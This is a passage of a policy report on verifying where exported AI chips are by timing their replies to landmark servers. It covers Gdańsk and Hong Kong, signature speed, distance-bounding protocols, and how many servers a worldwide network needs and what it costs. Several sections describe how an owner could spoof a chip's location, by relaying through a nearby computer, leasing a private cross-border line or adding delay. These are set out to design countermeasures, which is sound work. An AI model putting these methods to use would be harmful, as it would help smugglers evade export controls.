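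How suspicious a regulator should be of a failure depends on how often honest chips fail. Suppose 1,000 chips are registered in Gdańsk and ten of them are really in Russia. Those ten always miss the vacuum-speed limit. If half of the honest chips also miss it, the regulator has 505 failures, of which 2% are diversions. If only 1% of the honest chips miss it, there are about 20 failures, and half are diversions. A server close to the chips and fast processing therefore spare owners trouble and also make a failure more worth investigating. The honest failure rate doesn't affect how to interpret a pass, because none of the ten diverted chips can pass.

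The IAPS implementation memo's rule of waiting for repeated suspicious readings filters out congestion, which is temporary. It doesn't help a chip that is where its owner says it is but whose host computer always takes 0.5 ms, because that chip will fail every time. An inspector could identify such chips at installation by watching while the server times them. The regulator would then know which sites in Gdańsk can never pass, and could agree on an inspection schedule with their owners instead of opening a case each month.

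At other sites, a failure should lead to further checks. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether someone has broken the export rules, and a missed limit in Gdańsk provides much less certainty than that. In one of the video inspections they propose as a follow-up, an auditor directs the owner's staff through the data centre over live video, tells them which racks to open, and has them hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. Avellar and Grunewald rate this only moderately effective, partly because software can now fake a video feed. They rate on-site inspection higher, and it is not very expensive here because an inspector can travel from Warsaw to Gdańsk by train in about three hours.

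Automatic penalties are harder to justify. The memo discusses making chips slow down or switch off after failed checks, but only once the system has proved accurate and secure. In Gdańsk, such a rule, if it assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, would shut down every correctly located chip that needs more than 0.43 ms to answer, including those in the same room as the server.

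## Hong Kong and Shenzhen: a border inside one metropolitan area

A narrow river separates Hong Kong from the mainland city of Shenzhen, and many people commute across it every day. Hong Kong's data-centre districts are between 1 and 32 km from the boundary, so timing has to distinguish even shorter distances than in Gdańsk, which is 65 km from Russia. For most controlled chips, though, the boundary doesn't matter, because US export rules treat both sides as China. A regulator should check whether it matters for the chips it wants to locate before buying servers.

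### Hong Kong counts as China

*Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2020), a BIS final rule that took effect on 23 December 2020, deleted Hong Kong's separate entry in the export rules, so the licence requirements for China now apply there too. The rule carried out an executive order of July 2020, which responded to the national security law that Beijing had imposed on the city. The law firm Morrison Foerster, summarising the remote-access rule of November 2026, still counts Hong Kong as part of China for US export controls.

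A chip barred from China is therefore also barred from Hong Kong, so nobody needs to know which side of the river it is on. Counting Hong Kong as prohibited does not change the limits for Osaka, Singapore, Seoul or Taiwan, because each of them is closer to some part of the mainland than to Hong Kong.

The 2020 rule left a few differences between Hong Kong and the mainland, because Hong Kong still runs its own customs and export-control systems. An exporter needs no end-user statement from Beijing for goods going to Hong Kong, and may still have to enter Hong Kong as the destination in the US electronic export filing. BIS may therefore be able to tell chips declared for Hong Kong from chips declared for the mainland, even though it applies the same licensing rules to both.

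### What the January 2026 policy changed

Until 15 January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse any licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The exporter must show that the exports will not cause shortages for US customers, and that China and Macau together receive no more than half as much of the product as the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test each shipment. The revision does not name Hong Kong, but the 2020 rule treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a buyer there can presumably apply on the same terms.

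The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports from other countries and for in-country transfers, which the export rules define as a change of end use or end user within one country. A Hong Kong company with licensed H200s would need a further licence to sell them to a firm in Shenzhen, and would probably not get one.

If a company moved its own chips from Kwai Chung to its own building in Shenzhen, they would stay in the same country under the rules, with the same owner and the same use, but the licence could forbid the move. Applicants have to describe the physical security of the final recipient and explain how the receiving facility will keep unauthorised users out. If BIS approved a sale because it was satisfied with a particular building in Kwai Chung, it could require the chips to stay there, and which side of the boundary they were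 on would then matter. Under the January rule, BIS will also check applicants' statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include timing as well as inspection.

The border already matters to Beijing. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s are stored in Hong Kong because the Chinese government has not approved large imports. Several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000. The stockpile may not grow much, because Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. If some owners gave up waiting and installed their chips in Hong Kong, BIS might have to decide whether licences written for mainland sites covered Hong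 Kong.

A licence tied to a Hong Kong building would also not stop an engineer in Shenzhen from using a chip in Kwai Chung over the network. The January rule deals with this separately, by requiring exporters to list remote users in China and to confirm that no military user will get access.

### Limits for the main data-centre districts

Suppose BIS does issue a licence for a Hong Kong site and wants proof that the chip has not gone to Shenzhen. The table applies the placement rule to a server in each of six districts. The Hong Kong government has set aside land for data centres at Sandy Ridge, beside the boundary. The distances are approximate.

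| District of the server | Distance to Shenzhen | Time limit | Longest cable, p = 0.02 ms | p = 0.05 ms | p = 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai Wan | 32 km | 0.21 ms | 19 km | 16 km | 11 km |
| Tseung Kwan O | 29 km | 0.19 ms | 17 km | 14 km | 9 km |
| Kwai Chung | 18 km | 0.12 ms | 10 km | 7 km | 2 km |
| Fo Tan | 16 km | 0.11 ms | 9 km | 6 km | under 1 km |
| Tai Po | 10 km | 0.07 ms | 5 km | 2 km | none |
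| Sandy Ridge | 1 km | 0.007 ms | none | none | none |

At 30 km from the boundary, the limit is 0.2 ms, which would allow 20 km of cable if the chip responded instantly. Each 0.1 ms of processing reduces that distance by 10 km. Earlier sections treated 0.1 ms as fast processing, but in Hong Kong it uses half of the limit in the most favourable districts and all of it in Tai Po.

The mainland city of Zhuhai governs small islands south of Hong Kong, the nearest about 25 km from Chai Wan and Tseung Kwan O. A data centre there is unlikely, but counting the islands would lower the limit in both districts to 0.17 ms and, if processing takes 0.1 ms, the maximum cable length to 7 km. It would also remove much of the benefit of putting a server on the south side of the city, with the chips between it and Shenzhen.

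### One server for the city, the district or the building

A single server would have to be somewhere in the middle. Quarry Bay, on the north shore of Hong Kong Island, is about 29 km from Shenzhen, 6 km from Tseung Kwan O and 12 km from Kwai Chung. If cables are 1.5 times as long as the straight line, a signal takes nearly 0.18 ms to travel to Kwai Chung and back, which leaves a chip there less than 0.02 ms for processing under the 0.19 ms limit. Chips in Tai Po could not pass, because the signal's travel time alone would exceed the limit. So one server is enough only if the regulator doesn't need to clear chips in Kwai Chung, Fo Tan or Tai Po.

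One server per district works if processing takes 0.05 ms or less. The Kwai Chung server could then be up to 7 km of cable from the chips, which is enough to cover that district and neighbouring Tsuen Wan. In Tai Po the cable could be at most 2 km long, which might just cover the industrial estate. Tseung Kwan O and Chai Wan are about 4 km apart across the water, and one server could cover both even if processing takes 0.1 ms, as long as the cable is fairly direct.

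If a chip takes 0.1 ms to process its reply, it needs a server within 2 km of cable in Kwai Chung, and in the same building or next door in Fo Tan. Putting servers inside each building removes almost all of the cable, but this saves only 0.01 ms per kilometre. The chip still has to finish processing within the time limit in the table, and, as on the Johor Strait, adding servers cannot make up for a slow reply. If processing takes 0.15 ms, even a server in the same rack cannot clear a chip in Kwai Chung, and above 0.21 ms no server can clear a chip in any of the six districts.

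A server inside the building could time the chips without connecting them to the internet. This would help because some owners want data centres with no connection to outside networks, and O'Gara and colleagues list how timing could work there as an open question. The server could use the building's internal network, and an official could collect its signed records by hand.

The drawback, as in Jurong, is that the owner might move the server along with the chips. To detect this, servers in different buildings could time each other over fixed fibre lines. With dedicated timing hardware, they might measure a change of 0.001 ms in the round trip, which corresponds to 100 m of cable. The owner could add delay to hide a move that shortened the line, or replace a winding cable with a straighter one to hide a move that lengthened it. The server would therefore also need a tamper alarm and occasional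 visits, and it would be on Chinese soil.

Neighbouring machines can also ping each other, so that if an owner takes one away, the others detect its absence. Mark Tehranipoor, a computer engineer at the University of Florida who co-founded the company Caspia Technologies, describes such a system in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. He says that the check shows the machines are together but not where they are, and an owner could defeat it by moving all of them. Moving them across an ocean would be a large operation, but moving them from Fo Tan to Shenzhen would take a few van trips, although all the machines would be offline during the move.

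### Public routes and private lines

An ordinary ping would probably show a much larger difference in delay between the two cities than the distances suggest. Most public internet traffic leaves mainland China through gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so a reply from Shenzhen's Futian district to a server in Kwai Chung, 21 km away, might go north to Guangzhou first. That route is about 230 km in straight lines. If the cables are 1.5 times as long, the round trip takes about 3.4 ms, excluding equipment delays. A Hong Kong chip whose provider connects to the server's provider inside the city might need only 40 km of cable each way, for a round trip of 0.4 ms.

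A steady gap of 3 ms would come mostly from the way China organises its network, because the 21 km between the two districts accounts for only 0.2 ms. A limit of 1 ms would catch a smuggler who used an ordinary connection, but could miss one who used a more direct link. IAPS mentions the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering foreign traffic, and the country's hierarchical network as causes of long delays and odd routes. It regards them mainly as an obstacle to locating chips inside China, but at this boundary they also make Shenzhen look farther away than it is.

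Companies with offices in both cities avoid the detour by leasing a private line from a telecoms carrier, an ordinary commercial service that takes the signal straight across the boundary. If the chip in Futian has a straight private fibre to a point beside the Kwai Chung server, its signal travels 21 km each way and takes 0.21 ms for the round trip. A chip in Chai Wan, on the Hong Kong side, is about 15.5 km from the same server, but its signal travels through 23 km of cable each way and takes 0.23 ms. If both chips have the same processing time, the server receives the Shenzhen chip's reply first. No time limit could then accept the Hong Kong chip and reject the Shenzhen one, and calibrating the server against typical traffic would not help.

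Such a line is cheap compared with the chips. At the rough prices IAPS gave for dark fibre, 21 km would cost between $1,300 and $19,500 a month. CNA's sources put the price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland's unofficial market at more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, at the end of October. A year's rent at the highest price would be about a quarter of the server's price. A line across this boundary may cost more than this estimate, and it needs a licensed carrier on the mainland side. The licensing requirement is a weak safeguard because the main mainland carriers are state-owned, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that collusion with an internet provider makes it easier to fake a chip's location.

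Location estimates learned from typical delays are even less useful, because an error of about 100 km is enough to cover all of Hong Kong and Shenzhen, as well as Macau and Dongguan.

### How long a signature takes

Only the physical limit on signal speed can separate Hong Kong from Shenzhen, so the method works only if a chip can answer within 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds. In the basic check, the server's measurement includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply.

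Signing speed depends on the algorithm and the hardware. An ordinary server processor takes from a few hundredths of a millisecond to a millisecond or more per signature. Small security controllers are slower, and a separate Trusted Platform Module on the motherboard can take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. IAPS's implementation memo assumes a module built into the AI chip, which could be faster. If signing took 100 ms, even a chip in the same room would have a distance bound of 15,000 km, and the test would fail in Singapore too, where the limit is 13.1 ms.

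Neither the memo nor the chapter on location by O'Gara and colleagues gives a signing time for Nvidia's H100 or any later chip. Speed hardly matters for the purpose of Nvidia's attestation, which is to let a customer check, before starting work, that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware). The chip gathers measurements of its firmware and signs the whole report. Even if that took just 1 ms, it would be about five times the limit in Tseung Kwan O. As around Seoul, a regulator should therefore measure real reply times before buying any servers.

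The regulator could instead subtract the signing time. If a chip model never signs in less than 1 ms, the server can take 1 ms off every reading and calculate the distance from the remainder. But an owner might speed the chip up, for example by raising its clock rate. If signing became 10% faster, the server would subtract 0.1 ms too much, and the chip could be 15 km farther away than its calculated bound, which is half the distance from Tseung Kwan O to the boundary. The same speedup would add only 300 m if the reply took 0.02 ms to compute, so using a reply that is quick to compute is better than correcting for a slow one.

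### Timing a short reply and signing afterwards

The remedy suggested for Seoul, a short code instead of a signature, lets the chip do the slow work before and after the timed exchange. Before timing starts, the chip and the server set up an encrypted connection and agree on a new secret key for this session only. The chip signs its part of the agreement with its permanent key, so the server knows which chip holds the session key. This setup may take many milliseconds, but it isn't included in the measured time.

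The server then sends a long random number and starts its clock. The chip combines the number with the session key to produce a message authentication code, a short string that only someone with the key can compute. The chip returns the code, and the server stops the clock. Computing the code takes a server processor about a microsecond, far less time than most signatures take. Afterwards the chip signs a record of the random numbers and codes with its permanent key, so a third party can check the record later.

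The H100 already has circuits that could do this quickly. O'Gara and colleagues point out that it includes dedicated hardware for AES-GCM, an encryption method that also produces an authentication code. Nvidia added this hardware to protect traffic between the chip and its host computer, so using it for location checks would take new firmware and Nvidia's cooperation.

The message still has to reach the accelerator and return. In an ordinary server it passes through the network card, the host processor and the internal connection to the accelerator, each of which adds delay. Many AI clusters have network cards that can bypass the host processor by writing directly into an accelerator's memory. In Semiconductor Engineering, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes a security processor inside the chip with its own networking software. The chip would time its exchanges with trusted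 servers when it starts up, which he expects would distinguish North America from north-east Asia. The physical limit would be the same whether the chip or the server measured the time.

As an illustration with assumed figures, suppose a server in the same building has 0.2 km of cable to the chip, the switches add 0.005 ms, the path through the machine takes 0.05 ms and the code takes 0.005 ms. The reply arrives after 0.062 ms, which gives a bound of about 9 km. The chip would pass in Tai Po by less than a kilometre, and comfortably in Kwai Chung. If a signature that takes 0.5 ms replaced the code, the bound would grow to 84 km and the chip would fail everywhere in Hong Kong. A firewall that added another 0.1 ms would undo most of the gain from using the code, so the owner would have to give the landmark server a path around it.

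An accelerator that is busy training a model may also be slow to respond to a challenge. This should matter little, because one fast reply is enough and the owner can schedule the check for when the chip is less busy.

### Showing that the chip itself replied

Moving the signature out of the timed exchange creates a new weakness. Suppose the owner takes a licensed chip to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer beside the landmark server in Kwai Chung. If the owner can copy the session key from the chip to that computer, the computer can answer every challenge within the time limit, then send the record to Shenzhen for the chip to sign. The record will have a genuine signature and fast response times even though the chip is in Shenzhen.

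The later signature is therefore not enough. The session key must stay inside the chip, just like the permanent key, so the firmware must refuse to release it or to compute codes for challenges outside the timing test. The server can check the firmware through attestation before the timing starts, since the chip's report includes measurements of the software it runs. If the key is safe, the computer in Kwai Chung can only relay each challenge to Shenzhen, which takes too long. The signed record then adds no security, but BIS could use it as evidence against an owner who disputes the result.

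The host computer should not hold the session key either, or it could respond from Kwai Chung on behalf of an accelerator in Shenzhen. IAPS notes that in some newer products the processor and the accelerator are built together, which limits how far apart they can be. In those products the processor could respond without weakening the test much. In an ordinary H100 server the two are separate, so the code has to come from the accelerator.

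Cryptographers have studied this problem since the 1990s as distance bounding, partly to stop thieves from relaying the signals of contactless cards and car keys. One design makes the timed step simpler than computing an authentication code. The chip first picks a secret list of random bits and sends the server a commitment, which fixes the list without revealing it. In each round the server sends one random bit. The chip flips it if the next bit on its secret list is 1, leaves it alone if it is 0, and sends it straight back. A small circuit can do this in nanoseconds. After the last round, the chip opens the commitment to reveal the list and signs the bits it received and sent.

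A computer beside the server doesn't know the secret list, but it can guess the answer in each round, with an even chance of being right. It could instead send the distant chip an invented bit before the server's real one arrives. The chip's answer would reveal the secret bit, and the computer could then reply correctly. But the chip signs the bits it received, and half of the invented ones will differ from those the server sent, so this design relies partly on the signature for its security. Either way, the cheat has a one-half chance of surviving each round and about one chance in a billion of surviving 30.

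This method needs 30 fast replies, while an authentication code needs one. The server can ignore rounds slowed by congestion if it still collects enough fast ones and rejects the chip after any wrong answer. Existing accelerators lack the circuit this method needs, and network equipment along the route would probably add more delay than the circuit saves. For a first system in Hong Kong, an authentication code computed inside the accelerator looks like the better choice. The bit-by-bit method would be worth designing into new chips only if measurements showed that computing the code used up the timing budget, for instance at a site as close to the boundary as Tai Po.

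Timing cannot show which side of the border a chip is on at Sandy Ridge, or wherever the equipment is too slow. Authenticated satellite signals could locate an antenna, as in Paju, but O'Gara and colleagues say the scheme's operators would have to pay for access and might need a secure clock near the chip to detect replayed signals. Otherwise an inspector has to visit the building named in the licence. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that in-person inspections "don't really happen".

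## How many servers a worldwide network needs

Published estimates for a worldwide network range from a few dozen servers to 500. Much of that spread depends on whether the network has to locate a chip or only show that it is outside prohibited territory. One server in Singapore can show this for chips as far away as Kuala Lumpur. Taiwan's west coast needs four servers, and Hong Kong needs none because the export rules treat it as China.

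### The 2024 estimate and its cost

IAPS estimated, region by region, that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers at most. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are far from China and Russia, so several servers would probably be enough for each. East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe are closer, so a server there would cover only one metropolitan area or subregion. A regulator could also leave out places unlikely to host large clusters of chips. The plan would need revising from time to time because internet routes change.

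IAPS also gives cost estimates, which it calls extremely tentative. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance. Thirty-six servers would therefore cost $54,000 to $108,000 to set up and $72,000 to $234,000 a year to run, or $270,000 to $810,000 in total over three years. This agrees with the report's claim that the system would cost less than $1 million for several years. At the highest prices, the total would exceed $1 million towards the end of the fourth year for 36 servers, and within three years for 45.

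These prices don't include pay for the people who would run the network. A single engineer could easily cost more than the low estimate for all 36 servers.

### Where the $12.5 million comes from

In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus under $1 million for firmware. They credit both numbers to the 2024 IAPS report, but that report's cost note has the lower prices above, and its $1 million covers the whole system, including servers. The later IAPS memo with the same title gives no prices.

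The range most likely comes from an estimate, reported by Transformer in September 2025, that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed at roughly $25,000 a year each. Transformer attributed the estimate to IAPS without naming a document. The total is $2.5 million a year for 100 servers and $12.5 million for 500, which exactly match the ends of the range. Like Avellar and Grunewald, Transformer gives the $1 million as the cost of the firmware update alone.

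The newer estimate therefore has more servers and a higher price per server. The table shows the two effects separately, counting only annual running costs.

| Servers | At $2,000–6,500 each | At $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | $72,000–234,000 | $900,000 |
| 100 | $200,000–650,000 | $2.5 million |
| 500 | $1 million–3.25 million | $12.5 million |

Thirty-six servers at the newer price cost more than 100 at any of the older ones. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald break down the $25,000. It may include staff and physical security, which a network would need to withstand a hostile state. Renting servers could lower the price, and Transformer notes that the engineers who demonstrated the method on an Nvidia H100 used Google's cloud servers.

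Even the highest figure, $12.5 million, is affordable. It is less than 3% of the $450 million that, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027. The work of securing every server is a better reason than cost to ask whether 500 are necessary.

### Finding a chip takes more servers than clearing it

If a server in Sydney times a chip in Melbourne, about 710 km away, the reply arrives after about 11 ms, assuming the cable is 1.5 times as long as the straight line and processing takes 0.5 ms. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would have to be within about 1,670 km of Sydney. That circle includes every large city in eastern Australia, so it is nearly useless for locating the chip, but it easily rules out China, because the nearest land held by China is over 6,000 km from Sydney.

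Most academic work on network location tries to estimate a machine's location. The error falls only when a server is close to the machine, which could be anywhere, so researchers need servers nearly everywhere. AI Frontiers wrote in May 2025 that earlier research had achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 servers, and that a network aimed at countries of concern could probably be smaller and cheaper. Two months later, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, described the same approach, in which each chip pings a dozen or more scattered servers that locate it with a median accuracy of about 60 miles.

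According to the IAPS memo, *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2022), a system designed for decentralised networks, located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks sampled from a network of 3,500 nodes. The memo's summary gives the 100 km as a median error. The figure of 80 landmarks is for a single, densely connected continent. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) used 450 servers for similar precision in the United States.

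Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, studied how many servers they could drop from a large pool without changing the results. The pool was the 780 "anchors" that RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet, had in December 2022. They tried to locate 559 servers belonging to commercial VPN companies, which have an incentive to overstate how many countries they operate in.

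The test checks the country that the VPN company claims for each target. It divides the distance from each landmark to that country's nearest border by the measured time to get the speed the signal would have needed. If any of these speeds exceeds 153 km per ms, the test rejects the claim. The researchers chose that limit because it was the fastest speed they had seen between anchors at known places.

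Small sets of landmarks picked at random matched the full pool of 780 surprisingly well. Fourteen gave the same verdict as the full pool for 90% of targets, 50 for 95% and 180 for 97.5%, but complete agreement required all 780. Picking one landmark from each of the 96 countries in the pool did worse than a random set of the same size (93.9% agreement against 96.3%), probably because large countries got too few. Picking one from each of 481 cities did slightly better than random (99.6% against 99.0%).

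The best method started with 100 random landmarks, then added others step by step, choosing those that made the set most varied in location and network operator. It matched the full pool using about 250 landmarks, or 32% of the pool.

A regulator should not adopt 250 as the size of its own network. The study's test can only refute a claimed location, and it does so when a landmark far from the claimed country gets a quick reply. If an owner claims that a server in Frankfurt is in Malaysia, the test refutes the claim when the server answers a Frankfurt landmark within a couple of milliseconds. If the owner delayed every reply by 0.3 seconds, the test would accept the claim, because at 153 km per ms a signal can travel to the opposite side of the world and back in about 0.26 seconds. Owners of smuggled chips would add such a delay. The exclusion test accepts a chip only after a fast reply,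 so it needs servers near the places where chips are allowed, regardless of where smuggled chips may be.

The anchors are also mostly in the wrong places for export controls, with 438 of the 780 in Europe and 18 in Africa. The researchers needed a worldwide pool because they did not know which landmarks were near each target, but a regulator with a chip registry already knows roughly where each chip should be. Cho and colleagues cite work showing that a few landmarks near a target are enough to locate it to within tens of kilometres.

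### Placement as a covering problem

Choosing sites for the exclusion test is a set-covering problem. Given a list of candidate sites where a regulator could put a server and a list of chip sites to check, the aim is to cover every chip site with as few candidates as possible. A candidate covers a chip site if the length L of the cable between them satisfies the placement rule, L < 2B/3 − 100p. Here B is the server's distance from prohibited territory, whereas *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses the chip's distance.

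The table uses Japan as a small example, with seven cities as both candidate server sites and chip sites, and with China, Russia and North Korea as prohibited countries. The calculations assume 0.5 ms of processing and cables 1.5 times as long as the straight line. The reach is the greatest straight-line distance at which a chip passes.

| Candidate | Nearest prohibited territory | Reach | Cities covered |
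|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Russia, 940 km | 380 km | Tokyo, Nagoya, Sendai |
| Nagoya | North Korea, 850 km | 340 km | Nagoya, Tokyo, Osaka |
| Osaka | North Korea, 770 km | 310 km | Osaka, Nagoya, Hiroshima |
| Sendai | Russia, 710 km | 280 km | Sendai |
| Hiroshima | North Korea, 590 km | 230 km | Hiroshima, Fukuoka |
| Fukuoka | North Korea, 570 km | 220 km | Fukuoka, Hiroshima |
| Sapporo | Russia, 320 km | 110 km | Sapporo |

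The greedy method is a simple way to choose. At each step, it picks the candidate that covers the most remaining cities. Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka tie at three cities each, and starting with Tokyo leaves Osaka, Hiroshima, Fukuoka and Sapporo. A server in Osaka covers Osaka and Hiroshima, and Fukuoka and Sapporo then need one each, for a total of four servers.

Any plan here needs at least four servers, because Osaka, Sendai, Fukuoka and Sapporo must each be covered and no candidate server covers two of them. Finding a group of cities like this is a useful check, because it proves that a plan with one server per city in the group uses as few servers as possible.

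The greedy method doesn't always find the minimum. Suppose there are six chip sites and three candidates. The first candidate covers sites 1 to 4, the second covers 1, 2 and 5, and the third covers 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method takes the first because it covers the most sites, and then needs the other two to cover sites 5 and 6. The second and third alone would have covered all six. With a few dozen cities, a computer can find the true minimum.

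Errors in the inputs affect the number of servers more than the choice of algorithm does. If every Japanese connection were as slow for its length as the Tokyo–Osaka route in IAPS's example, the Tokyo server's reach would fall to about 270 km and Osaka's to about 220 km. Sendai and Hiroshima would then need their own servers, raising the total from four to six. A regulator should measure the real routes before signing any hosting contracts. IAPS recommends such a survey at possible sites to keep the number of servers down.

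The covering rule may also slightly overestimate how many servers are needed, because it counts a chip as cleared only if one server can clear it alone. Two servers in different directions can sometimes clear a chip that neither could clear by itself.

### Abu Dhabi, Hanoi and Almaty

Three more cities show how little a map of continents reveals about how close a prohibited country is. This depends on which of their neighbours are prohibited. BIS's October 2023 rule on advanced chips, which the IAPS report cites, presumed that licence applications would be refused for countries under a US arms embargo and for Macau. Exporters also needed a licence for another group of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, but BIS did not presume refusal for them. BIS has changed its rules several times since, so the distances below apply only while the countries they refer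 to stay on the prohibited list.

Iran holds Sirri Island, about 160 km across the Gulf from Abu Dhabi, and the Iranian mainland is about 230 km from the city. The distance to the island gives a server in Abu Dhabi a time limit of 1.07 ms. If processing takes 0.5 ms, the server covers chips within about 38 km.

Dubai is too far away to share that server and is closer to Iranian-held land. Abu Musa, an island that Iran holds and the Emirates claim, is about 75 km from Dubai. This sets a limit of 0.5 ms, so a chip that needs 0.5 ms of processing fails even beside the server. With 0.1 ms of processing, a Dubai server could cover chips up to about 27 km away. A regulator could decide that nobody will build a data centre on Abu Musa and measure to the larger islands and the mainland instead. That would roughly double the distance, but the regulator would have to monitor the island.

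Hanoi is nearly as hard to cover as Hsinchu. It is about 135 km from the Chinese province of Guangxi, which gives a limit of 0.9 ms. With 0.5 ms of processing, one server covers chips within about 27 km, and with 1 ms no chip in the city can pass. Plenty of commercial fibre crosses the land border with China, so a regulator would have little justification for assuming that signals travel no faster than they typically do.

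Almaty, the largest city in Kazakhstan, is easier. The nearest Chinese territory is about 240 km to the south-east, on the far side of Kyrgyzstan. The round-trip limit is therefore 1.6 ms, and one server covers chips within about 73 km if processing takes 0.5 ms, or 40 km if it takes 1 ms. Russia is more than 800 km away, so it doesn't affect the limit.

### Counting the hubs

The next table lists these cities with those from the earlier cases. It uses the arms-embargo list of October 2023, which included both Cambodia and Myanmar, but leaves out North Korea when considering South Korea, for the reason already given for Seoul. The reach is again based on an assumed 0.5 ms of processing and a cable 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance.

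| Hub | Nearest prohibited territory | Time limit | Reach | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, seven cities | Russia or North Korea, 320–940 km | 2.1–6.3 ms | 110–380 km | 4 |
| Seoul | China, 350 km | 2.3 ms | 120 km | 1 |
| Busan, with Daejeon and Gwangju | China, 620 km | 4.1 ms | 240 km | 1 |
| Taiwan's west coast | China, 125–235 km | 0.83–1.57 ms | 22–71 km | 4 |
| Singapore, Johor and Kuala Lumpur | Cambodia, 960 km | 6.4 ms | 390 km | 1 |
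| Hanoi | China, 135 km | 0.9 ms | 27 km | 1 |
| Almaty | China, 240 km | 1.6 ms | 73 km | 1 |
| Abu Dhabi | Iran, 160 km | 1.07 ms | 38 km | 1 |
| Dubai | Iran, 75 km | 0.5 ms | none | 1, with faster processing |
| Warsaw | Belarus, 148 km | 0.99 ms | 32 km | 1 |
| Gdańsk | Russia, 65 km | 0.43 ms | none | 1, with faster processing |
| Hong Kong | counts as China | – | – | 0 |

These hubs need 17 servers between them. IAPS's five distant regions add 15 more, if "several" servers in each means three. A dozen other cities would probably need one each: Helsinki, Tallinn, Riga, Vilnius, Delhi, Mumbai, Bangkok, Ho Chi Minh City, Jakarta, Manila, Doha and Riyadh. Vilnius is about 30 km from Belarus and Ho Chi Minh City about 55 km from Cambodia, so servers there, like those in Dubai and Gdańsk, would work only with faster processing. That makes 44 servers in total, which fits IAPS's "several dozen".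 At IAPS's prices, they would cost $330,000 to $990,000 over three years, just within its $1 million limit.

This count is rough, especially for Africa. IAPS wrote about restricted countries such as China and Russia, which are far from most of Africa, but the arms-embargo list of October 2023 also included several African countries. Johannesburg is about 465 km from one of them, Zimbabwe, so a server there would reach only about 170 km, and Cape Town would need its own. Three servers for the whole continent would leave gaps, though few African cities host large numbers of AI chips.

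A single server per hub also leaves no backup. If the Hanoi server went offline, no other server could clear the chips there. For this reason, the IAPS memo recommends giving each chip several server addresses. Two servers in every place would bring the total to 88, close to the bottom of Transformer's range of 100 to 500, and would cost $2.2 million a year at $25,000 each. A careful planner might reach 100 this way, but a plan that only has to clear chips probably wouldn't need 500.

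The number of chips hardly affects how many servers the network needs. A server that timed 100,000 chips once a day, with 20 challenges each, would handle 2 million exchanges a day, or about 23 a second. IAPS expects standard servers to be adequate because the job is simple.

If chips answer slowly, fewer servers are worth buying. If chips need 1 ms to answer, none can pass in a city less than 150 km from prohibited territory. That excludes Hsinchu, Hanoi, Warsaw, Dubai, Gdańsk, Bangkok, Ho Chi Minh City and Vilnius, as well as Helsinki and Tallinn if Russia's islands in the Gulf of Finland count. In Abu Dhabi, chips could pass only with at most 7 km of cable between them and the server. Eight to ten of the 44 servers could then not clear any chips, and a regulator would do better to spend the money on inspections in those cities.

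### What a longer or shorter list changes

If China were the only prohibited country, the network could be much smaller. Abu Dhabi is about 2,400 km from the nearest Chinese territory, so one server there could accept replies that take up to 16 ms and would cover chips within about 1,000 km, including those in Dubai, Doha and Riyadh. One server in Warsaw, about 4,200 km from China, could replace those in Gdańsk, Vilnius, Riga, Tallinn and Helsinki. These two changes alone would cut the count from 44 to 36.

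Adding a country to the list can shrink a server's reach, and so raise the number of servers needed, even far from China. Bangkok is about 820 km from China but only about 200 km from Cambodia and 140 km from Myanmar. With neither neighbour on the list, a Bangkok server has a limit of 5.5 ms and a reach of about 330 km. Listing Cambodia cuts the limit to 1.3 ms and the reach to about 55 km. Listing Myanmar cuts them to 0.93 ms and about 29 km, which would not cover all of greater Bangkok. Because Thailand appears so often in the US smuggling cases, BIS should decide whether to list either country before it rents servers there.

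A single city can also change category suddenly, as Hong Kong did in 2020. If BIS began to treat it as a separate destination again, the network would need a server in each of its data-centre districts. Rented servers suit rules that change this often better than purpose-built ones, because a regulator can end a lease in one city and start one in another.

Proving that a chip is in one particular country is much harder than proving it is outside a short list of prohibited countries, because every neighbouring country must be ruled out. Almaty's time limit, for example, would fall from 1.6 ms to 0.2 ms because Kyrgyzstan is some 30 km to the south. Adding servers would not help between Singapore and Johor, because chips on both sides are too close to the border to pass at ordinary processing speeds.

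If BIS wanted timing evidence for each registered site, it would need one server per site. For a thousand data centres, that would cost $25 million a year at Transformer's price, about 20 times as much as 44 servers. Each server would still leave 15 km of uncertainty for every 0.1 ms of processing time, so BIS would still have to send someone to check the address.

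## Who should own, host and run the servers

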